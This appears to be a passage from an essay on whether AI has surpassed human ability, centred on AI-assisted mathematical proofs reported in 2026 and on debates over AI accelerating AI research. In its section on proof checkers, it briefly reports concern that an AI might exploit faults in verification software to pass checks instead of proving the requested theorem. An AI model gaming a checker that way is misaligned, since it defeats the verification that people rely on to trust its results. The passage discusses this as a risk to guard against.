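Credit for the discovery is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he had stored unpublished work on these systems, including dissertation drafts, in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than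 the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

Other scientists disagree about how much the agents contributed. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who says such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He adds that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre, at King's College London, gives the agents more credit because they started with a broad direction and used their own judgement about what mattered in the data.

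Whoever is right, the case mainly supports the view that AI multiplies what people can already do. If Mestre's work describes the same system, a doctoral researcher had already found it, although he used Claude extensively during his doctorate. If the agents were first, they found it by noticing a pattern, counting repeats and checking the literature. A trained biologist can do all of that, but no biologist could have examined so many candidates in a day.

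### Can quantity become height?

The best reason to think that more human-level thinking can lead to thinking beyond the human level is that AI can combine knowledge from many fields. One hundred specialties form 4,950 pairs. A person who masters three specialties covers three of those pairs, but an AI that is expert in all 100 covers every one.

Some discoveries only require putting two literatures together. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while others reported that fish oil made blood less thick. Researchers hadn't connected the two findings. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support.

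Swanson found this link by himself, so finding such links isn't beyond human thinking, but nobody has time to look for them between every pair of fields. AI has already found some mathematical results by combining fields. Links that require expertise in ten fields at once might be impossible for any one person to find, even if a specialist could follow each part.

Making more attempts is less promising. If each attempt has no chance of success, pass@k is zero however many attempts there are. If each has a tiny chance, somebody still has to recognise the one that succeeds. In the interview *Terence Tao*, Patel compares the astronomer Johannes Kepler to a language model at a high temperature. Kepler spent years trying relationships between the planets' orbits, including one based on nested geometric solids, before he found his laws of planetary motion. Patel suggests that millions of AIs could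 search in the same way.

The mathematician Terence Tao replied that Kepler also needed Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any before them. Those observations showed that the theory of nested solids was off by about 10%. Without good data, extra attempts can make matters worse. Kepler found his third law from only six data points, and Tao thinks he was lucky that it was right. Johann Bode later fitted a formula to the planets' distances from the Sun. Uranus and the asteroid Ceres matched it, but Neptune was far off. If 1% of wrong formulas fit the data by chance, and 10,000 AIs each propose a wrong formula, about 100 of those formulas will fit.

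Tao thinks that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, and that the hard part now is deciding which ones are good. A better theory can look worse at first. For example, Copernicus's model of the solar system was less accurate than Ptolemy's older one, which had the Earth at the centre. Progress also often requires giving up an assumption, such as the belief that the Earth stands still. Many copies of an AI will struggle with this if they all make the same assumption.

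However, researchers also build on each other's results, so a problem that none of them can solve today may become manageable after a thousand smaller discoveries. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, cites an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler that partly supports this. They compared AI agents that shared a world with agents that worked alone. Interaction helped most when the agents had to build and maintain a body of technology together, and less when the goal was "only to find one record-setting object".

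Another thousand competent physicists would probably have produced special relativity before Albert Einstein published it in 1905. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of the equations, and Einstein's crucial step was to give up the idea of a single true time for everyone. Only one or two thousand physicists held academic posts in 1900, so another thousand would have increased their number by half or even doubled it.

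This answer assumes that some of the extra physicists would have been willing to doubt that there is a single true time. Lorentz knew the equations as well as anyone but still believed in a single true time, so a thousand copies of him might have refined his theory for decades. The answer also assumes that other physicists would have recognised the better theory. An automatic check against experiments couldn't have picked it out, because Lorentz's theory and Einstein's made the same predictions. Finally, it assumes that the physicists would have been working after James Clerk Maxwell published his equations for electricity and magnetism. In 1850, before he had done so, even ten thousand physicists would have had little reason to look for such a theory.

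General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a better example of what speed and breadth could add. Einstein had the first idea in 1907 and finished the theory in 1915. In 1912 he asked a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, for help finding the geometry he needed, which Bernhard Riemann had begun to develop in the 1850s. A physicist who already knew that geometry would have saved some time, and one who thought ten times faster might have finished in about ten months. A thousand competent physicists would have helped less, because few people saw the problem as Einstein did.

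A thousand copies of an AI that matched the best person in every field would be more like a thousand Einsteins than a thousand competent physicists. But the copies would all think alike, just as a thousand copies of Einstein would probably all have shared his objections to quantum mechanics.

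## What AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 show

From 2015 to 2025, people solved about three famous open problems in mathematics a year, none of them with AI. In 2026 there were 13 solutions, and AI contributed to every one, according to a count in Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). Pagel worked from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, so the count depends on which problems its editors consider famous. One of the 13 is a proposed theory of quantum gravity, which nobody can check the way they would check a proof. Still, the increase is too large to be explained by how the solutions were counted.

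Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can exceed the limits of human thinking, because the best mathematicians had failed to solve these problems and a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a solution can also come from working longer or knowing more fields, and the results of 2026 differ in how much each factor contributed.

### Six results from May to November

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) had tested the model on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model solved this one by itself, and people then checked and rewrote the proof.

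The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and give infinite values. In September, OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents showed that they can if an outside force drives the fluid. How much people contributed is disputed. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about progress he had made with the number theorist Levent Alpöge. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result that needs no outside force.

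In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. People had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The task is to decide whether any combination of choices meets every condition. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero, and the AI found one that needs fewer. Anthropic posted its own refutation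 and said a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Other researchers published simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He set the direction but writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

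Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ operations, or a trillion when $n$ is 10,000. With an exponent of 9/4, it takes about $n^{2.25}$, or a billion, ignoring constant factors. The proof also shows that no method can have a lower exponent. Over several decades, people had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2.

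### How the unit-distance disproof works

Nine mathematicians studied the unit-distance disproof and published a shorter version, with comments from each of them, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

If you place $n$ points in a line, one unit apart, you get $n-1$ pairs at distance 1. A square grid gives about $2n$, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair uses two points. In 1946, Erdős did better by counting pairs at a longer distance in the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, as 1 + 64 and as 16 + 49, so a point in a large grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. If you shrink the grid until that distance is 1, you get about $8n$ pairs. Using 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, instead of 65 gives about $16n$.

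Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours. But only some primes work, and they keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow very quickly to fit the distance. The best that Erdős could get was

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The exponent sinks towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better, so that for any fixed $\delta > 0$, no large set of points has as many as $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs.

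His grid can be thought of as the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Some primes split into two factors in this system. For example, $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one factor by the other gives

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3+4i}{5},$$

which lies exactly one unit from zero. Adding this number to any point moves the point by exactly 1, so it can be called a unit step. An arrangement with many unit steps has many pairs at distance 1.

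OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. In these systems, each number has $f$ positions in the plane instead of one, and a unit step moves all of them by exactly 1. The construction takes the numbers whose positions all lie within a fixed distance of some centre, then keeps only one position for each number. This gives an ordinary set of points in the plane. Suppose it contains $n = A^f$ points and each has about $B^f$ neighbours at distance 1, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed and greater than 1. Then the number of neighbours is

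$$B^f = n^{\log B / \log A},$$

which is a fixed power of $n$, as a disproof requires. If $A$ were 1,000 and $B$ were 2, each point would have about $n^{0.1}$ neighbours.

The hard part is getting enough unit steps. A prime that splits completely in one of these systems gives $f$ pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives $2^f$ combinations. Not every combination corresponds to a number in the system, but the combinations fall into $h$ classes, and comparing two from the same class produces a unit step. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least $2^f/h$ combinations, so there are at least that many unit steps.

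This fails if $h$ grows too fast as $f$ increases, as it does in many familiar sequences of number systems. But in the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences, called infinite class field towers, in which $h$ grows no faster than some fixed number to the power $f$. Using several primes at once then replaces the 2 in $2^f$ with a number large enough for the power to outgrow $h$. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, noticed that powers of the factors of a single prime, such as 101, would also work. That version gives an exponent of only about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$, still enough to refute the conjecture. In a separate refinement, Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014.

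Mathematicians already knew most of these ingredients. Alon and colleagues trace the pigeonhole argument to work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and the control over which primes split to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Others had used the same towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The main new idea was to let $f$ grow. The model kept the size of the region fixed and used larger and larger number systems, whereas anyone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally choose one system and take more and more of its points.

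### Why people missed it

Sawin explains that the natural approach looks like a dead end because you get Erdős's bound again whichever single number system you choose. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using different number systems. He thought of letting $f$ grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out.

According to Thomas Bloom, to find the construction a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough about class field towers to finish. Few people would even have tried to disprove Erdős's belief. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had thought a little about the problem, but trying to disprove it never occurred to him. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* also attributes the success to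 assuming that Erdős was wrong and making a considerable effort with known methods, but adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

Melanie Matchett Wood goes further, believing that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent on the model's solution. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. If she is right, the disproof is a very good example of AI multiplying what people can already do. But she formed this opinion after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious".

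A later experiment supports Wood to some extent. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward its partial results and failed attempts, and arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI's model. So persistence with a different model can achieve a lot. However, the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they already knew it was worth the effort.

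OpenAI's model showed more than persistence. Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning, says the model ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and became methodical when it reached the crucial one. It spent most of its effort building a counterexample, though nearly everyone in the field believed there wasn't one. Shankar regards this as evidence that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". The model also produced the mathematics in a single attempt, so running a huge number of copies can't explain its success.

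Gowers proposed a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, written as $k$ binary digits, and let $t$ be the time the expert then needs. The difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible sets. Ten digits of hints would mean about a thousand possibilities, and thirty would mean about a billion. For the unit-distance disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers thought that such a list was fairly short, even allowing for how surprising the first hint was. He guessed that the proof Larry Guth and Nets Katz found for a related problem about distances would need a much longer one.

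In May, Gowers could still suggest that AI had an advantage only on problems that can be solved with wide knowledge and patience. But he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people couldn't easily dismiss as easier than expected.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts 38,263 more than that, which is an error of about one in a million. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that such errors always stay small. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the prediction, then for some constant $C$ and all $x$ from 2 upwards,

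$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x.$$

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann expressed this in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros control these errors. He proposed that all of the zeros lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to find.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had improved on earlier work on a related question. Scientific American published Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that month. The successful attempt ran from October 6 to November 16. It began after OpenAI announced a new result related to one of Sergei Stepanov's methods.

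Stepanov's method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, using polynomials that have zeros of high multiplicity. For example, $x^3$ has a zero of multiplicity three at $x = 0$. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes passages from Alpöge's announcement, in which he says that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified problem and guided Claude to the right setting for them. This led them to imitate multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested making the chain $\sqrt{X}$ steps long when dealing with primes up to $X$, and Alpöge expects this one line to astonish other mathematicians. For primes up to a million, the chain would have a thousand steps.

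Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, credits Claude with the whole idea of the chain, but Alpöge himself credits it more specifically with the length. Either way, Claude contributed an important idea and didn't just fill in details. Alpöge's part was also important, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found the right setting without him.

Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers counted 175,187 files, containing about 17 million lines, no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge and Claude also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish. He says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. According to Pagel, no human has read the Lean version.

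Reading 250,000 pages at 20 pages a day, a fast pace for difficult mathematics, would take 34 years without a day off. The proof is therefore close to what one person could read in a working life, although Alpöge expects mathematicians to shorten it enormously. No person could have written its 819,000 lemmas in six weeks, but a person could plausibly follow any one of them, so the proof's length is evidence of AI's speed more than of an ability to think beyond human limits.

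### What a proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. If one line establishes $A$ and another establishes that $A$ implies $B$, the kernel accepts $B$. It rejects any step that its rules don't allow.

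The kernel can't tell whether the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose you write in Lean that

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$. This looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The statement is false. Here the mistake would soon come to light, because no proof of it could pass. A mistake that made a theorem easier than intended would be more dangerous, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass every check.

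Longer definitions leave more room for such mistakes. Buzzard says that an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He also looked at the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. Three of the papers without Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI retracted them.

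The Riemann proof passes these tests. Its final theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had examined that definition long before. Under it, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the easy zeros at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this theorem, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves. The day after the proof was released, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that both the theorem's wording and its proof are correct.

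That leaves the possibility of a fault in the checking software. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI became very good at finding such faults during 2026, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving what they had asked for. Breitner hasn't seen an AI do this unless somebody explicitly told it to. He wrote one of two new checkers that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that his checker accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the exported file in just over three minutes. Other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted them.

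So people can be almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although nobody can explain why, which is very unusual in mathematics. The checks don't show which of the 819,000 lemmas contain new ideas, whether a much shorter proof exists, or whose earlier work the argument depends on. Wood had raised the last problem in May. The model's unit-distance paper didn't properly cite several closely related results. Mathematicians would normally assume that an author who omits such work had never seen it, but they can't assume this about a model trained on nearly everything.

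### Does a proof have to be understood?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians need more than certainty from a proof. They say that proofs have always been intelligible and shareable, and that they have a special value because a reader can, in principle, check one without trusting anybody. Someone who runs Breitner's checker on the Riemann proof will learn that the theorem is true, but not why, and will have to trust the software.

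De Toffoli and Duede are right that something valuable is missing, but this may not make the triumph empty. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages across hundreds of papers, and mathematicians relied on it for decades although hardly anyone had read it all. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. A machine-checked proof that nobody has read is more reliable than many proofs that people have read, even if people learn less from it.

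AI proofs can also be made readable. The nine mathematicians reduced the unit-distance disproof to a few pages that a graduate student in number theory could follow. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, quoted a complaint that most or all of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts. According to the same complaint, someone asked Claude for a clearer version of one of them and got it, so some of the obscurity is just bad writing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage, but think that doing it well could greatly expand what people can explore.

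The dispute over the word "proof" has little bearing on whether AI thinks better than people. Nobody had any way to establish that the Riemann hypothesis was true, with or without understanding, until Claude and Alpöge found one in November.

### Are mathematicians dethroned?

In September, after the Navier–Stokes result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that humans are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). This already looks hard to deny as a claim about who will prove most new theorems. OpenAI's October release alone contained more papers than most mathematicians could write in several lifetimes, and the results of the next six weeks included the most famous open problem of all.

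But mathematicians do more than prove theorems. Toby Ord says that AI has not yet shown that it can ask important questions or found new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the great problems without those skills.

Both can be right about the record so far. People posed all six problems described here, and had spent decades deciding that several of them mattered. Patel's reply is still a serious challenge, because mathematicians had expected problems like these to need more than skilled problem-solving. In March, Terence Tao told Patel that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that proving it will take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, the proof's 17 million lines contain one or the other, and AI has already done part of what Ord says is missing. If they contain neither, founding fields matters less for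 solving hard problems than Tao thought.

The first possibility seems more likely, because Claude and Alpöge had to find a substitute for multiplicity among the whole numbers. Even if it is right, founding a field on a new idea differs from using the idea once, because a field needs people, or perhaps AIs, to see which further questions the idea makes worth asking. In May, Gowers guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories and asking interesting questions too, and his other predictions from that time have held up well.

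Daniel Litt's comments in May show how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. He wrote that the unit-distance disproof was the first result by an autonomous AI that he found exciting for its own sake, but he thought it unusual for a well-known problem to be solved by a clever argument without new theory. In his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where many people work on long research programmes instead of single problems, AI had made almost no difference, though he didn't expect this to last. Six months later, Claude and Alpöge used methods from across number theory to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

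Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof with AI's help. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were still predicting 2035 just before the announcement. People who knew the problem well and people who study forecasting both thought a proof needed abilities AI wouldn't have for years.

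### Height, persistence and breadth

Famous solutions can give a misleading picture of AI's ability if nobody counts the failures. Litt noted in May that the best autonomous results came from giving AI whole lists of problems and seeing which it solved. If a system tries a thousand problems and solves ten, those ten may just happen to suit it. Wood made a similar point about the many times AI had wrongly claimed a proof.

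The objection that AI picked problems from a list because they turned out to be easy is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Gowers distinguishes between proofs and counterexamples. A counterexample can come from trying many constructions until one works, and AI has a large advantage there because it can keep trying for longer than people can. The unit-distance result fits this description. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly fits, because it required finding one fast method that people had assumed didn't exist. Simpler proofs appeared quickly, which suggests that the method was within human reach once people knew to look for it.

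The November results are different because they can't be proved by trying examples. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to rule out a misplaced zero in infinitely many possible places. A proof that the matrix exponent can't be lower than 9/4 has to rule out every faster method of multiplication, including those nobody has thought of. Broad knowledge helped, since the Riemann proof draws on so many parts of number theory that few people could know them all. But many experts had worked on these problems with most of the same literature, some of them for decades, and had not found an argument that worked.

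Effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. In May, Scientific American published *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026), about how few people were working on the Riemann hypothesis. Others were afraid to try because of its reputation. Claude had no career to risk, and it could write in weeks what would take a person many lifetimes. A few good ideas followed by an enormous amount of routine work would look the same as a much deeper insight, at least until somebody has read the proof.

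There may also be a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can fix them, one person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI, and AI's advantage was mainly speed. Failing to fix them wouldn't show that no person could have proved it.

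The year's results show that AI can now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and patience and wide reading no longer seem enough to explain its success in November. That is height as people ordinarily measure it in mathematics. The surpassing view remains open because it requires ideas that no person could have had, and the one AI proof that outsiders have examined in detail contains none. The Riemann proof is the best place to look for such ideas. Mathematicians could apply Gowers's measure to it by working out how many hints an expert would have needed, but they first have to find out what the hints are.

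## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

A computer can check a proof, test a program or score a game of Go in seconds. AI's clearest superhuman results, including the mathematical proofs of 2026, have come on tasks like these. Most paid work can't be checked this way. If AI remains superhuman only on tasks a computer can check, it could outperform every mathematician and still give only average advice on how to run a company.

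### A proof and a business strategy

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at proving theorems. The model can write a thousand attempted proofs overnight, and proof-checking software can pick out the three that are valid. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those three. The software's results don't depend on luck, since a valid proof passes every time it is checked.

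Now suppose the developer wants the model to give better advice to a bakery chain that plans to expand into a new city. The chain can try only one strategy and may need three years to learn how well it worked. Even then, the result depends heavily on luck. If a good strategy succeeds 55% of the time and a mediocre one 45%, the developer would need results from about 390 chains for each strategy to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards. The developer could instead ask experienced managers to rate the model's plans, but then their judgement limits how much the model can improve, as it does with any grader who never sees the results.

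Long projects are hard to learn from even when the outcome is clear. If a project takes three months, one round of training on it also takes three months, even if all the attempts run at once. The model then gets a single score for thousands of decisions. Practical work is slow to learn for similar reasons. A robot can practise plumbing in a simulator, but only on the faults somebody thought to simulate.

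These limits could change. The figure of 390 chains applies to a learner that sees only whether each one succeeded. A good manager also reads the accounts, talks to customers who stopped coming, and can learn a lot from one failure. People become good at business with the same poor feedback that a model would get. Current training methods need far more examples than people do, so a method that needed as few would remove much of AI's disadvantage.

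### What has carried over so far

Some of what models learn on checkable tasks helps elsewhere. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers built the first ones for school mathematics and simple programming, and Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that these models are now useful in many other fields. But he also thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything. For example, GPT-6 can't edit his videos, even though it can solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

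Epoch AI's test of models on its own office work gives an idea of the gap between checkable tasks and the rest. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That doesn't mean they could do two-thirds of the job, because a chart with one serious error may be useless. Mantell and Stewart also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. The game takes planning, but a computer can always check whether a run was won.

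Social science is a more demanding test, because researchers have to choose their questions as well as answer them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This may be because textbooks explain at length how to design a sound study, while it is harder to write down what makes a question important. So some research skill has carried over well beyond mathematics and programming, but the ability to choose questions has lagged.

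### AI research as the bridge

Even if skill at mathematics doesn't help AI advise bakeries, AI might still get better at advising them by improving how models learn. This is Patel's main argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

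His argument starts from the fact that much of AI research is checkable. A researcher who changes how a model trains can measure how well it then predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI companies also care much less about why something works than mathematicians do, many of whom are disappointed by a proof that nobody understands. A training method can be worth billions even if nobody understands it.

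Patel thinks that AI research has plenty of discoveries that someone persistent and well read could make. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. An improvement made for one task can also help with others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

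The argument becomes much stronger if each improvement helps produce the next, as when a better model does more research and so produces a better model still. Suppose the first improvement is worth 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 8, and the one after that 6.4. Each gain is four-fifths of the one before, so the total can never exceed 50 points. If each gain is instead larger than the last, and arrives at least as quickly, progress speeds up until something else stops it. Researchers call this acceleration a software-only singularity when it happens without additional computing hardware.

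In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would choose it over the best human researchers in the world working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down by much.

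Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now believes it is. The group was right to update, but a model that has just failed this badly isn't a strong basis for forecasting the following year. The group also checked the new forecast against simple extrapolations of recent trends, which mostly put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But those extrapolations mostly stop at that milestone, and going on to AI that beats experts at nearly everything depends on the bridge argument being right.

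### Does better AI research make AI better at everything?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that many people with longer forecasts reject that step. They think an AI that is superb at AI research would still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. In the bakery example, a better learning method might learn as much from 20 expansions as today's methods learn from 400, but someone would still have to open the shops to produce the data.

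Patel replies that AI researchers can improve the data without knowing much about the fields it covers. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which is ordinary work for AI researchers.

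This is good evidence about pretraining, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Filtering helps when the useful information is already in the data, but it can't supply the results of a drug trial that hasn't happened. The reply works best for fields where people have written down a great deal that models still use badly, which may include a lot of office work.

Progress is also hard to measure. Patel quotes a critic, Cindy Wu, who says that climbing a metric "involves defining it", and that turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly argues that AI can take over the "number-go-up" tasks in AI safety research, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Patel is right that some good measures already exist, but the dispute is about whether raising them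 also produces good judgement about bakeries.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to transform the engineering side of AI research. Engineers can measure how many words a chip processes per second and what each answer costs, so AI agents can keep improving both. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at this kind of engineering in a few years, and thinks AI could automate much of pretraining research in two or three. But he expects the result to be cheaper, faster versions of today's models, not models that are "dramatically different in nature". This is close to the view that AI will multiply what people can already do. The weak point in his argument is that cheaper experiments also make it easier to find a different kind of model, and Lambert himself says good ideas are about to become much more valuable.

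Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback loop is strong enough. Patel (2026) interviewed him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil isn't certain the loop will stall, but he thinks there isn't enough evidence so far to expect that fixed amounts of computing power and real-world data will support improvement by many orders of magnitude.

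Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, because full automation presumably includes physical work, which may take years longer than outperforming experts at desk work. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for so many examples to "melt away" once AI does the research. People learn from far fewer examples, so this could well happen eventually. But the method may still be hard to find, and human AI researchers have been looking for it for a long time.

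### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

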